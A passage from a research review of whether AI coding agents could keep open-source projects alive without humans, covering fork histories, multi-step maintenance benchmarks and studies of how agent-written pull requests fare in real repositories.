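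Valkey had the easiest start. Outsiders had made 54% of the commits to Redis in the year before the license change, and within six months of the change every regular outside contributor had stopped contributing to Redis. Eighteen of the 29 people who worked on Valkey had worked on Redis before, and 13 of the 29 were at Amazon. Google's two contributors account for 41% of the lines added to Valkey, but most of those lines came from two pull requests that only reformatted the code.

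Foster concludes that the two forks that started at a foundation, OpenTofu and Valkey, drew contributors from a wider range of organisations than the one that started at a company. Starting at a foundation could plausibly cause this, since no single company can change the terms again. But several companies had already agreed to share the work on both forks, and that agreement may be why they chose a foundation.

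Foster's counts end in September 2024, when OpenSearch was almost three and a half years old, OpenTofu about a year and Valkey six months. Only OpenSearch had passed the three-year mark, and the counts can't show how any of the three was doing in 2026. They also cover only commits, not users.

### Five bottlenecks

None of these studies makes the most useful comparison, between forks that survived and forks that died despite similar code and staff. Foster and the survey of fork maintainers cover only living forks. The Wikipedia and GitHub counts include dead forks but don't record who worked on them or who funded them. The five bottlenecks below are therefore inferred from what surviving forks had, what maintainers complained about, and a few documented deaths. All five inferences are reasonable, but some have much better support than others.

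Code upkeep is the easiest need to establish. A fork's developers must find and fix the problems that the original's team used to fix for them, and the studies of code exchange show that most forks get little or no help. In the survey by Businge and colleagues, bug and security fixes were the most common technical motive for keeping a fork. There is less evidence that forks fail over upkeep. Linux's own version of the C library, the basic code that almost every program on the system uses, did lose on technical merit. The GNU project's developers improved the original until Linux went back to it. OpenTofu suggests that newcomers can at least keep a large codebase going for a year without anyone who has worked on it before.

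The survey is also the best source on review, the job of deciding which changes to accept. Thirty-four of the 105 maintainers cited how people ran the original as a reason for forking. Eighteen of them described maintainers who left issues or pull requests unanswered for a long time, and 15 described maintainers who would not accept a feature. One respondent's pull request had collected 218 comments and was still open after more than three and a half years. Another forked after hearing nothing about some bug fixes, and closed the fork when the original's maintainer merged them about a month later. More than half of the 18 people Zhou and colleagues interviewed had made their copy intending to contribute to the original, and developed it separately only after meeting an obstacle.

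This shows that poor review drives contributors away. Whether it also ends projects is less certain, although in one clear case, Ariatosca was retired because nobody with permission to merge had time to do it. Reviewing faster would help only if the decisions were also good. Maintainers told Zhou and colleagues that a project that accepts everything becomes hard to maintain and use, but that some users will leave and fork a project that keeps a narrow scope. An agent that answered every pull request within minutes would still have to make this tradeoff.

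Questions, bug reports, security holes, and changes in other people's software arrive whether or not anyone has planned for them. One fork in the survey exists because an outside service changed its interface, which broke a program the fork's future maintainer used every day. In another case, the original developers had written fixes for newer versions of the PHP language but never released them. After waiting more than a year, a user forked the project just to publish a release. The evidence on incoming work is weaker than the evidence on upkeep or review, because it comes from individual stories and most of the statistics count commits. Robles and González-Barahona note that Git, the system that stores most repositories, copies the whole history of the code, but bug trackers and mailing lists were still difficult to copy at the time of their study. A new fork could therefore have all the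 code but no list of its known bugs.

How much users trust a fork is hard to measure, but their choices give some indication. In the registry data from Businge and colleagues, 59% of JavaScript originals had at least two other packages depending on them, compared with 16% of forks. The average original had 80 dependents and the average fork 1.7. On NuGet, the averages were 106 for originals and 0.4 for forks. On Google Play, 71% of the original apps had at least 10,000 downloads, compared with 19% of the forks. Distrust doesn't explain the whole gap, since forks are younger and many deliberately serve a narrow purpose. Some forks are also used more than their originals. A JavaScript package called selenium had 97 dependents while its fork, selenium-server, had 2,046, apparently because the original's developers had stopped working on it. In 2004, the developers of XFree86, which drew windows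 on the screens of many Unix computers, changed its licence. Companies and developers endorsed a fork called X.Org, and the original died.

The last bottleneck is standing, which covers accounts, money and legal responsibility. All of Foster's forks exist because a company used its legal power to change a licence. In one case from the survey, the founders of a project still had control after several years away. They came back, removed the people who had been maintaining it, and closed the source. Three of those maintainers and a fourth person now run a fork. The GNU project keeps strict copyright records, so its developers couldn't merge the Linux changes to the C library because nobody could establish who had written them.

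A lack of standing can clearly stop people from working on a project, but it's much less clear how much money or legal backing a fork needs. A company such as Amazon brings engineers, lawyers, customers and publicity at once, so the success of a fork it supports doesn't show which of these mattered. A comparison with relicensed projects that never got a lasting fork might help separate their effects, but Foster's study includes no such projects.

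### Would cheap labour have been enough?

Perhaps these five problems share one cause, a shortage of labour. Maintainers review slowly because they are busy. Forks miss fixes and accumulate bug reports because nobody has time to read the original's commits or deal with the reports. Users may distrust small forks mainly because they expect the developer to give up. Lack of time and loss of interest also made up about a third of the reasons for failure in Coelho and Valente's study. If human forks die because labour is scarce, agents that supply it cheaply could save most of them, and the rest of the list would matter much less.

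OpenTofu's 31 regular contributors, none of whom had worked on Terraform before, kept developing it for at least a year. Agents could plausibly do the same with any codebase they can understand, and could follow changes to the original more closely than most forks do. They could probably also take on much of the routine review and incoming work.

But forks with plenty of labour still lacked things that labour couldn't supply. Between OpenSearch's first year and the year to September 2024, the number of regular contributors from Amazon rose from 7 to 40, while the number from elsewhere rose only from 2 to 6, so the project still depended on one company's budget. It got a neutral owner only when Amazon gave it away. The maintainers whom the returning founders removed were already doing the work but had no right to continue. The developers of Linux's C library had written useful changes that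 the GNU project couldn't legally accept.

The people who worked on these forks also had their own use for the software, as did about half of the rescuers whom Avelino and colleagues surveyed. Amazon had customers who needed OpenSearch, and the people behind OpenTofu came from companies that used Terraform. An agent can replace the programmer, but a fork still needs an organization with accounts, a legal identity and its own reasons to care whether the software works.

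The owners of the original project would have the same cheap labour as the fork, so they could respond to it much faster. Users could also have agents maintain private copies, which would leave a public fork with fewer potential users.

A single committed sponsor may be enough to keep a fork alive, even without a broad community. OpenSearch lasted more than three years with Amazon employees writing most of its code. This is encouraging for agents, which may not have to attract contributors from ten companies. But Amazon's staff also made decisions about OpenSearch throughout those years. In a project without humans, the sponsor could provide the accounts and the money but would have to leave every decision to the agents.

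## Whether agents can keep changing a codebase without breaking it

Researchers have measured code upkeep more than the other four bottlenecks, because a computer can do much of the grading by running a project's tests before and after an agent's change and counting how many pass. Most of these measurements cover a single change, but agents in charge of a project would make hundreds, each building on the last. Since early 2026, several research groups have tested agents on sequences of this kind.

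### What a one-off test leaves out

SWE-bench Verified, long the standard test of coding agents, consists of 500 real issues from 12 Python projects. The agent gets an issue and the project's code from just before the developers fixed it. After the agent writes a patch, the grader runs tests that the agent hasn't seen. Some failed before the developers' fix and should now pass, and others already passed and should still pass. The next task starts again from code that people wrote.

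An agent therefore never has to work with the results of its own earlier changes. Suppose two agents fix the date library that rejects 29 February. One corrects the leap-year rule in a shared function, and the other pastes the corrected rule into four places that read dates. Both patches pass the tests, but anyone who later adds support for another calendar to the second version has to find and change all four copies.

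METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that maintainers would not merge many of the patches that pass SWE-bench's tests. Counting taste and design as well as passing tests also changes the ranking of models on Senior SWE-Bench, another one-off test. According to *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench* (Ehrenberg, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 56.8% for passing the tests, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 46.5%. On the stricter score that also counts taste and design, Claude Fable 5 led with 29.1% to GPT-5.5's 15.9%.

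### SWE-CI: counting later rounds for more

Chen and colleagues built the 100 tasks of SWE-CI from 68 Python projects, each with at least three years of active maintenance. Each task has a base version of the code and a later target version, separated in the project's real history by an average of 233 days and 71 commits. Agents have up to 20 rounds to get from the base version to the target.

Two agents, normally running the same model, share the work of each round. The architect reads the list of target tests that still fail, looks for the causes in the code, and writes at most five requirements in plain language. The programmer then changes the code to meet them but is not allowed to run any tests. A separate system runs the tests, and the next round starts from the code the programmer left.

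To score a version c of the code, Chen and colleagues count the target tests it passes, n(c), and compare this with the count for the base, n(base), and for the target, n(target). The result is the normalized change, a(c):

- If c passes at least as many tests as the base, a(c) = (n(c) − n(base)) / (n(target) − n(base)).
- If c passes fewer, a(c) = (n(c) − n(base)) / n(base).

A value of 1 means that the agents have reached the target, 0 means no net progress, and −1 means that they have broken every test that passed at the start. EvoScore is a weighted average of these values over all N rounds, in which round i has weight γⁱ:

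EvoScore = (γ¹a₁ + γ²a₂ + … + γᴺaₙ) / (γ¹ + γ² + … + γᴺ), where aₙ is the value for the last round

With γ = 1, every round counts equally. With γ = 2, each round counts twice as much as the one before, so an agent loses points if it makes quick progress and then stalls because its own earlier code is hard to change. In the example below, the base passes 100 tests and the target passes 200.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | EvoScore, γ = 1 | EvoScore, γ = 2 |
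|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A: tests passed | 150 | 180 | 160 | | |
| Agent A: normalized change | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.633 | 0.643 |
| Agent B: tests passed | 180 | 170 | 140 | | |
| Agent B: normalized change | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.633 | 0.543 |

For γ = 2, the weights are 2, 4 and 8. Agent A gets (2 × 0.5 + 4 × 0.8 + 8 × 0.6) / 14 = 9.0/14, and agent B gets (2 × 0.8 + 4 × 0.7 + 8 × 0.4) / 14 = 7.6/14.

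Agent A wins even though it broke at least 20 passing tests in its last round. EvoScore uses the net count, so an agent that repairs 30 tests and breaks 30 others appears to have made no progress, even though features that used to work are now broken. For a public project, the zero-regression rate is more useful, which is the share of tasks in which an agent never broke a passing test. The rate was below 25% for most of the 20 models, and only two, both versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus, exceeded 50%. For 12 of the 20, regressions became more frequent in later rounds. Chen and colleagues suspect that agents finish the easy requirements first and then resort to trial and error on the hard ones.

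They also compared the agents' code with the developers' own on tasks the agents had solved. On Pylint, which checks conventions such as naming and line length, 15 of the 20 models scored better than the developers. On the maintainability index, which takes into account how many branches the code has, all 20 scored worse. The agents had changed fewer lines than the developers, which suggests that they added new behaviour to existing functions instead of reorganising them as a person would have.

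SWE-CI is both easier and harder than real maintenance. The architect gets a list of tests from a later version of the project that the current code fails, so it knows more exactly what users will want than real maintainers do. But the programmer isn't allowed to run the tests, which real programmers normally can. Chen and colleagues also chose periods in which a project's dependencies stayed the same, so the tasks don't include adapting to changed dependencies, one of the main reasons finished software needs work.

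### SWE-Milestone: the same work, alone and in sequence

A low score on a long task could just mean that the individual steps are hard. To test this, *SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark first called *EvoClaw*, gave agents the same steps under two conditions. Each step started either from the developers' code or from the code the agent had left behind.

They first had to cut real histories into sensible steps. A single commit may only correct a spelling mistake, while a release can combine hundreds of commits, so they used milestones, which are groups of commits that together deliver one piece of functionality. The procedure for finding them has four stages:

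1. A program goes through the commits between two releases and records which earlier lines each one changed, which functions it touched and which files tend to change together.
2. An AI agent picks out the commits that start a new line of work. Helper agents gather related commits around each of these, and a coordinating agent assigns every commit to exactly one milestone.
3. If one milestone changes lines that another introduced, it depends on that milestone. An agent looks for less obvious dependencies, such as one function calling another, and then splits milestones that are too large and merges those that are too small.
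4. Agents rebuild the project milestone by milestone and run its tests. When a commit won't apply, this usually reveals a missing dependency, which they add to the graph.

People then checked that the written requirements contained everything needed to solve each task. The result was 98 milestones from seven projects in five programming languages. Agents received a milestone only after submitting all the ones it depended on.

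Deng and colleagues scored each milestone by the harmonic mean of recall and precision, which is low if either one is low. Recall is the share of the newly required tests that the agent made pass. Precision is (fixed + 1) / (fixed + broken + 1), where "fixed" is the number of newly required tests that the agent made pass and "broken" is the number of tests that should have kept passing but now fail.

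Agents scored above 80% when each milestone stood alone. In sequence the best result was 38.03%, from Claude Opus 4.6 in an open-source harness called OpenHands. On the machine-learning library scikit-learn, Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 93.2% to 21.1%. No model got more than 13.37% of milestones completely right in sequence, and most of those came early and depended on little else. (A summary of *EvoClaw* on the conference website gives the 13% as a share of projects completed, but it is a share of milestones.)

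An agent can get scores like these even when most of the software still works. A milestone has on average about 17 failing tests to fix and 6,218 passing tests to keep intact. An agent that fixed all 17 but broke 100 of the others (1.6%) would have a precision of 15% and a score of 26%. Users might still notice those 100 failures.

Cumulative recall grew almost linearly over the sequences for the strongest models, so they were about as good at adding the tenth feature as the second. Cumulative precision levelled off for every model. The agents could still build what they were asked to, but the codebase they were adding to contained more and more broken behaviour.

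Deng and colleagues studied Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness, by tracking each test from when it broke until the agent repaired it or the run ended. In later milestones, a growing share of failures was inherited from earlier work. The most common root cause, at about 57% of events, was faulty logic in the right part of the code, which sometimes stopped later tests from running. The agents that did best read a lot of code and ran tests moderately often. Agents did worst when they kept editing the same files without testing them.

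### Larger steps and worse structure

Agents that sustain a project must also be able to make large changes. *SWE-EVO* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025) gave agents the release notes for the next version of a Python project and had them make all the changes at once. The 48 tasks come from seven projects, and the developers' changes covered 21 files on average. Each task starts from the developers' code, so the benchmark tests single large changes and doesn't measure how agents' errors accumulate. The best reported result was 25% of tasks solved, by GPT-5.4. Its predecessor, GPT-5.2, solved 72.80% of SWE-bench Verified but at most 22.92% of these tasks.

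The 25% figure is uncertain. The same paper's results table lists two Chinese models, GLM-4.7 and GLM-5, as solving 39.58% and 37.50% of the tasks in one harness, but 4.17% and 8.33% in the other. SWE-EVO also reports that no combination of model and harness solved about 64% of the tasks, which would limit every model to about 36%. Unless that count left out the two GLM runs, some of these numbers must be wrong. Even if the 25% is correct, the sample is only 48 tasks, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 15% to 39%. SWE-EVO does support the conclusion that the models of its time failed at most release-sized changes.

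*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) started agents with an empty folder, so that every design decision would be their own. It has 36 problems with a total of 196 checkpoints, and at each checkpoint the agent has to extend its program. In one problem, the agent writes a tool that searches Python code, then adds support for JavaScript and C++, and eventually for Go, Rust and Java. An agent that built Python into every function at the start has a lot to rewrite. GPT-5.5 did best, passing 14.8% of checkpoints, and no agent passed all the checkpoints in any problem. To pass a checkpoint, the program must also pass all the tests from earlier ones, so a single early mistake that is never fixed makes the program fail every later checkpoint. When only the tests for the new requirements are counted, GPT-5.5 passed 28.1% of checkpoints.

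Orlanski and colleagues also measured how the code changed, using two metrics called verbosity and erosion. Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicated or match a list of wasteful patterns. Erosion measures how much of the program's complexity is concentrated in a few large functions. A function's mass is the number of independent paths through it times the square root of its number of lines, and erosion is the share of total mass in functions with more than ten paths. For example, a function with 20 paths and 100 lines has a mass of 20 × 10 = 200. If the rest of the program is ten functions with 2 paths and 25 lines each, their combined mass is 10 × (2 × 5) = 100, and erosion is 200/300, or 67%.

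Erosion increased in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. The agents' code was 2.0 times as eroded and 2.3 times as verbose as code from 473 Python projects that people had worked on, and it got worse faster. Telling agents to write clean code improved the initial code but didn't slow its decline.

*Needle in the Repo* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents for particular kinds of bad structure, using 21 small C++ projects. Each project comes with a request that an agent can satisfy either by following the existing design or by taking a tempting shortcut. Hidden tests check the behaviour, and separate structural checks look for the shortcut. In one project the agent has to make an addition function work for four types of number. Agents in 17 of the 23 combinations of model and setup wrote a separate copy of the function for each type, which worked but failed the structural check. The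 average pass rate over all projects was 36.2%, and the best was 57.1%. Agents did much better on single changes (53.5%) than on series of changes (20.6%). In 13.3% of all attempts, the code passed every behavioural test but failed on structure.

Some of the structural checks are debatable. They search the text of the code for signs of a shortcut, and one looks for a type named in the style of the existing code, such as SortView or IHitSorting. Many programmers would also accept four short addition functions. The 13.3% is therefore the share of attempts that worked but departed from the design Zhu and colleagues had in mind. The share that would cause a maintainer trouble is probably lower. The agents also weren't allowed to run their code, so the other failures include mistakes that a compiler would have caught.

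### Is the code hard to change, or just wrong?

Agents could do worse on their own code for two reasons. The code might be correct but badly organised, in which case agents need to get better at design. Or it might contain mistakes that nobody noticed, in which case they need better ways to check their work.

In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents have more trouble building on their own changes than on developers' changes. They took 100 sequences of three changes from 50 Python projects and had agents do the second and third changes twice, once after the developers' earlier changes and once after their own. The models were GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, each in five harnesses. Agents solved 5.6 percentage points fewer of the later tasks after their own changes. When all earlier tests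 also had to pass, the gap was 14.0 points.

In 68% of cases, the code an agent inherited from its own previous work already failed an earlier test. Agents rarely fixed these failures, and only 1.9% of those tasks ended with every test passing, compared with 23.7% of the same tasks when agents started from the developers' code. When the inherited code passed all earlier tests and didn't already solve the next task, agents succeeded 57.0% of the time on their own code and 54.3% on the developers', a difference that could be due to chance. So the agents' correct code was no worse a starting point than the developers' code.

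*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, by Cuadron and Gupta (2026) at Amazon, reports nearly the same result from a larger experiment. The researchers made 280 chains of 20 requests from the histories of 140 Python projects. Each request went to an agent with no memory of the earlier ones and no information about whether they had succeeded. When the researchers made sure the earlier work was correct, agents did only 1 point worse on their own code than on the developers', averaged over eleven models, though the gap was 3 to 4 points for three models. When the previous request had gone wrong unnoticed, agents failed the next one 9 to 19 points more often than they did on the developers' code.

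However, *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) reports that, across four benchmarks and four leading models, later success fell more often when agents built on agent code than when they built on human code, even in chains of two steps. The size of the effect varied by model and type of task, which fits with the 3 to 4 points that Cuadron and Gupta found for some models.

Unnoticed mistakes seem to explain most of the decline over short sequences, but the ugly code that Orlanski and colleagues measured could still cause decline over longer ones. The typical change in the sequences that Pan and colleagues used was 17 lines long, and technical debt has little chance to build up over three such changes. Even 20 requests may be too few for a function to grow so tangled that no agent can safely edit it.

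Unnoticed mistakes are a serious problem for a project without humans, because agents are also bad at finding them. Cuadron and Gupta had each of their ten models review finished solutions from all ten. Half of the solutions were wrong, and the reviewers' verdicts were right 53% of the time. Seven models each accepted at least 77% of the wrong solutions, and the other three each rejected at least 41% of the correct ones. When agents got a single message from outside that something had failed, and one attempt to repair it, the share of chains they completed rose from 51% to 59%. In a project without maintainers, such messages could come from users' bug reports, but by then the mistake would already be in a release.

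### How much newer models have closed the gap

The first five benchmark papers tested models from early 2026 or before, except for GPT-5.5 in SlopCodeBench. Cuadron and Gupta's BOBA-Bench shows how much has changed since. In the table, a chain counts as completed if every test passes after the last request. It counts as flawless if the agent also got every request right the first time and never broke a passing test.

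| Model | Chains completed | Flawless chains | Chains with a regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.2% | 27.5% | 42.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61.6% | 50.5% | 28.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.7% | 55.8% | 22.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.2% | 33.3% | 42.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.2% | 38.7% | 35.1% |

Anthropic released Opus 4.8 in May 2026 and Opus 5.5 in September. From the first model to the second, the share of flawless 20-request chains doubled from 27.5% to 55.8%, and the share with a regression fell by almost half. If each request carries the same risk, the chance of a mistake per request fell from 6.3% (1 − 0.275^(1/20)) to 2.9%.

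Cuadron and Gupta emphasise a different contrast, between the 95% of single requests that agents complete and the 51% of chains. An agent that succeeds 95% of the time would get through 20 independent requests without a mistake only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰), close to the average flawless rate of 39%. Much of the drop therefore comes from small risks adding up over many requests. Agents reach 51% because they sometimes repair an earlier mistake.

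Progress on SlopCodeBench has been much slower. On Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* leaderboard, GPT-6 Astra fully passes the most checkpoints, 32 (16.33%), compared with 29 (14.80%) for GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 5.5 is at 14.29% and Claude Fable 5.1 at 13.27%. Astra's code is half as verbose as GPT-5.5's but slightly more eroded. Neither this leaderboard nor BOBA-Bench includes the newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

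Differences in the instructions may explain why the two benchmarks disagree. A BOBA-Bench chain comes with about 12,000 words of specification, or 600 per request, and three different AI models had to agree that each specification matched its hidden tests. In SlopCodeBench, the agent has to think of many edge cases itself. Newer models have apparently become much better at carrying out a long series of clear requests, but only a little better at anticipating what the requests leave out. Users who file issues rarely describe what they want in that much detail, so agents would need both skills to sustain a project without humans.

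### Objections to the benchmarks

All the benchmarks based on real histories use public code, and the models may have learned some of it during training. Deng and colleagues concede that they can't fully rule this out for individual milestones. Memorization would normally inflate scores, so it can't explain why agents do badly when they work through tasks in sequence. But it could exaggerate the gap between those scores and scores on tasks that start from the developers' code, because a remembered patch fits that code exactly and may not fit what the agent wrote earlier.

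Cuadron and Gupta checked whether memorisation affected their results. Three Claude models, including Opus 5.5, could reproduce 14 to 19% of sampled changes almost word for word, but they didn't complete measurably more chains in the projects they had memorised. The check could have missed an effect of about ten points. Memorisation also doesn't easily explain Pan and colleagues' finding, because the disadvantage disappeared when the agents' earlier code was correct.

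Another objection is that hidden tests can fail a good solution. For example, the developers' tests may call a function by a name the agent had no way of knowing. In the data from Pan and colleagues, 26% of the inherited failures involved missing names or mismatched function calls, and some of these could be harmless differences in design. But agents' success rate on new tasks was still 4.4 points lower on their own code when the only inherited failures were wrong results. SlopCodeBench avoids the naming problem by testing programs only from the outside, and agents still fail most of its checkpoints. The objection is a good reason to distrust the exact scores, especially those from Needle in the Repo, but the general pattern remains.

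The lack of a human comparison is a bigger weakness. In benchmarks that replay history, the developers' changes always pass all the tests, because the developers wrote most of the tests and the researchers kept only the cases where everything passed. The commit history also leaves out mistakes that people corrected before committing. Nobody has given programmers the same 20 requests, with the same hidden tests and no feedback. Brooks's estimate that 20 to 50 percent of repairs introduce a new defect suggests that programmers would break things too.

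Finally, 20 rounds cover far less work than three years of development. At the average pace of the SWE-CI histories, 71 commits in 233 days, a project gets about 330 commits in three years. If agents had a 2.9% chance of a mistake on each, as Opus 5.5 did in BOBA-Bench, they would make about ten mistakes that the developers' tests would have caught, and probably more, since one mistake makes the next more likely. The chance of making none would be less than one in ten thousand. At Opus 4.8's error rate, they would make about 20 mistakes.

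A project can survive ten such mistakes in three years. Popular software ships with worse, and users tolerate it if someone fixes the problems quickly. How long each mistake lasts matters more, and agents look weakest at fixing them. Without outside feedback, they repaired only 14 to 33% of the tests that failed in BOBA-Bench. Agents in a real project could do better, because they could keep every test they write and run all of them in CI after each change. They could also do worse, because they would have to handle library updates and decide which changes are worth making, and these benchmarks test neither.

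## How agents' changes fare in real projects

Benchmarks use hidden tests to grade an agent's changes. Real projects don't have these, so a maintainer has to read each change and decide whether to keep it. Agents sustaining a project alone would have to make that decision themselves. Public repositories now hold millions of pull requests from agents, which show how often people accept this work, what happens to it, and how much work people still add.

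### How often people merge agents' work

Popescu, Gros and colleagues (2026) collected 111,969 GitHub pull requests from June to August 2025 for *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild*. About 91,000 came from five agents and 20,910 from people. The researchers identified the agents by the traces they leave. OpenAI's Codex and GitHub's Copilot use branches whose names begin with "codex/" or "copilot/", Google's Jules and Cognition's Devin have their own bot accounts, and Anthropic's Claude Code normally adds a line to the pull request's description. The researchers excluded pull requests with signs of these agents, other known agents or ordinary bots from the human sample. Users can switch off Claude Code's line, so some of the "human" pull requests probably contain agents' code, which would make the two groups look more alike than they are.

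People merged pull requests from Claude Code and Codex more often than those from other people, and pull requests from Copilot and Devin less often. LogicStar's public tracker of agents on GitHub shows the same order in a much larger count. LogicStar calculates its merge rate by dividing merged pull requests by closed ones. The right-hand column below shows merged pull requests as a share of all those opened.

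| Author | Merged, as a share of closed | Merged, as a share of opened |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 93% | 87% |
| Jules | 93% | 87% |
| Claude Code | 87% | 78% |
| Cursor's agent | 84% | 55% |
| People | 80% | 72% |
| Copilot | 77% | 62% |
| Devin | 74% | 62% |

Cursor's agent has a higher merge rate than people among closed pull requests but a much lower one among all pull requests, because a third of its pull requests were still open. Newer merge rates are higher. Amplifying, another tracker, counted 4.4 million pull requests marked as Claude Code's over eight weeks in the summer of 2026, and people had merged 92% of them.

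A high merge rate doesn't mean that anyone reviewed the code carefully. Three quarters of the Codex pull requests that Popescu and colleagues sampled were in repositories with no stars, compared with 40.5% of people's. The median time to merge for merged Codex pull requests was half a minute. Many of these users were probably accepting a change they had just asked for, and some may have read it in a chat window first. In more popular repositories, merged Copilot changes took about as long to merge as people's, which suggests similar scrutiny, and the merge rate was about 27 percentage points lower.

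Many agent-written pull requests are revised before maintainers merge them. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) examined 567 Claude Code pull requests in 157 projects. Maintainers merged 84% of them, but only 55% of those were merged without revision, so about 46% of the 567 entered the project as first submitted. People also revise their own pull requests after review, but the revisions depend on someone asking for them.

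### What becomes of the code

If agents' code were worse, people might have to rewrite it sooner. To test this, Popescu and colleagues took 1,560 commits from each agent and 1,560 from people, normally the first commit with real changes in a merged pull request. They then looked at the nearest later commit within three days, one week and three weeks, and calculated three rates:

- Survival rate = added lines that are still unchanged / all added lines
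- Churn rate = lines later added or modified in the same files / all changed lines
- Deletion rate = lines later deleted / all changed lines

If an agent adds 40 lines and 30 of them are unchanged a week later, the survival rate is 75%. A line counts as changed even if someone only reformats it.

Nearly half of human commits still had all their added lines after three days. The share was lower for every agent at every interval, and agents' code also had more churn and slightly more deletions. The differences in survival were small, with a Cliff's delta between −0.05 and −0.14. A delta of −0.14 means that, for a randomly chosen agent commit and human commit, the probability that the human one survived better is 14 percentage points higher than the probability that the agent one did. Survival is measured from the agent's commit, before anyone reviewed it, so some of the rework may have come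 before the merge.

Other studies disagree, sometimes about the same agent. Claude Code's commits had notably high churn in Popescu and colleagues' data. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) counted later commits to the most-changed file of each pull request over 90 days and found that Claude Code had lower churn than people or any other agent in the study.

Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) show in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* how much such results depend on the method. They analysed the same 854,139 lines, from 2,802 merged pull requests in 215 repositories, in 88 ways. They measured the hazard ratio, which is below 1 when agents' lines are less likely than people's to change at any given moment. In their earlier study of these lines, *Will It Survive?* (2026), the ratio was 0.76 for agents that a developer directs, mostly Copilot, so those agents' code lasted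 longer than people's. For Devin, which works more independently, the ratio was 0.95, too close to 1 to show a difference.

The result for the directed agents held up in nearly all the new analyses, but the result for Devin did not. Devin's code appeared to change sooner than people's in 15 of 22 comparisons across repositories, but in only 3 of 22 once the calculation accounted for how lines in the same repository tend to change together. Comparisons within the same repository showed no difference. The results also depend on which files are included. Third-party code copied into a project made up 34% of people's lines and under 4% of agents', and updating such a copy can change every line in it at once. Including this code raised the share of people's lines that had changed from 30% to 50%.

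The evidence therefore doesn't show that people throw agents' code away faster than people's. Lines can also survive because nobody uses them, so survival is only a loose sign of quality. For a project without people, the more important finding is that people made most of the changes to agents' code, however Rahman and colleagues counted, so the long-term survival figures describe code that people were looking after. They also cite a study by Sawada and colleagues, which put the human share of maintenance on files created by agents at about 83%. Agents do fix some of their own mistakes. In another study cited by Rahman and colleagues, Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that agents' pull requests were more likely than people's to need a fix within 30 days, and that the same agent made about 70% of those fixes.

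### Which kinds of change break things

A breaking change alters something that other programs rely on, for example by renaming a function or removing one of its inputs. Ferdous, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers*, looked for such changes in Python projects with at least 100 stars. Their program compared the code before and after each change and searched for 17 patterns. Agents introduced a potential breaking change in 3.45% of the file changes they made, and people in 7.40%. The type of task made a large difference:

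| Type of task | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| New features | 2.89% | 7.74% |
| Bug fixes | 2.69% | 5.32% |
| Performance improvements | 4.12% | 0.90% |
| Refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does) | 6.72% | 4.36% |
| Chores (routine upkeep) | 9.35% | 4.95% |

Agents did better than people on features and fixes, and worse on every other kind of change. Of those other kinds, refactoring matters most, because a project needs it to keep technical debt down and it should by definition leave users unaffected. An agent-run project would need a lot of refactoring, given how agents' code deteriorated in the benchmarks.

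The comparison is imperfect because the program flags deliberate changes as well as accidental ones. For example, a maintainer may remove an outdated function on purpose and announce it in the release notes. The program also flags changes to functions that no other program uses. People's pull requests touched about seven times as many Python files as agents' did, so people and agents were probably doing different work. Still, the pattern is plausible, because a new feature mostly adds code, whereas refactoring requires the agent to know how other programs depend on the existing code. Much of that information isn't in the repository.

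### What maintainers would accept

The merge statistics mix careful reviews with approvals given without much thought. To separate them, METR paid four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest to review 296 agent-written patches for issues in SWE-bench Verified. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches from the same benchmark, all of which the projects had merged. They weren't told who had written each patch.

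The maintainers accepted only 68% of those 47. Their judgements are evidently noisy, so METR divided each agent's acceptance rate by 68%. An agent with a 34% acceptance rate, for example, would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would not have merged about half of the agents' patches that passed the tests, and the agents scored on average 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than with the tests.

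Maintainers rejected patches mainly because they didn't solve the problem, broke other code, or were of poor quality. Later models tended to have less serious failures. Maintainers accepted barely more patches from Claude Opus 4 than from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many of Opus 4's failures were only about code quality, where the earlier model had failed the tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mostly on quality. METR found weak evidence that the maintainers' acceptance rate was rising 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores. Among models that were the best available at their release, the difference was 4.1 points and not statistically significant.

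Maintainers ignored missing tests, which helped the agents, but each agent had only one attempt and no feedback, which hurt them. Tests can also reject correct solutions. OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that did this. The newest model METR tested dates from September 2025, so its figure of "half" may be well out of date.

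*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark for which Cognition had maintainers of 36 open-source projects write tasks and the rules for grading them, spending more than 40 hours on each task. Some rules are blockers, which means the maintainer would refuse a change that violated them. A solution that violates any blocker scores zero, and the others get a weighted score for everything they do right, including readability and style. The grader runs ordinary tests and also checks that the agent's own tests fail on the old code, since a test that passes before the fix doesn't test the fix. It also checks that the agent left unrelated files alone. An AI model judges qualities that a program can't easily measure.

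One task is to add a function that a C++ program will use to print all its warnings. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and wrote the rest directly to the error output. The program behaves correctly now, but if someone later changes the function to send warnings elsewhere, only the first line of each of these warnings will go there. The maintainer had therefore listed this as a flaw that must be fixed before the change can be merged.

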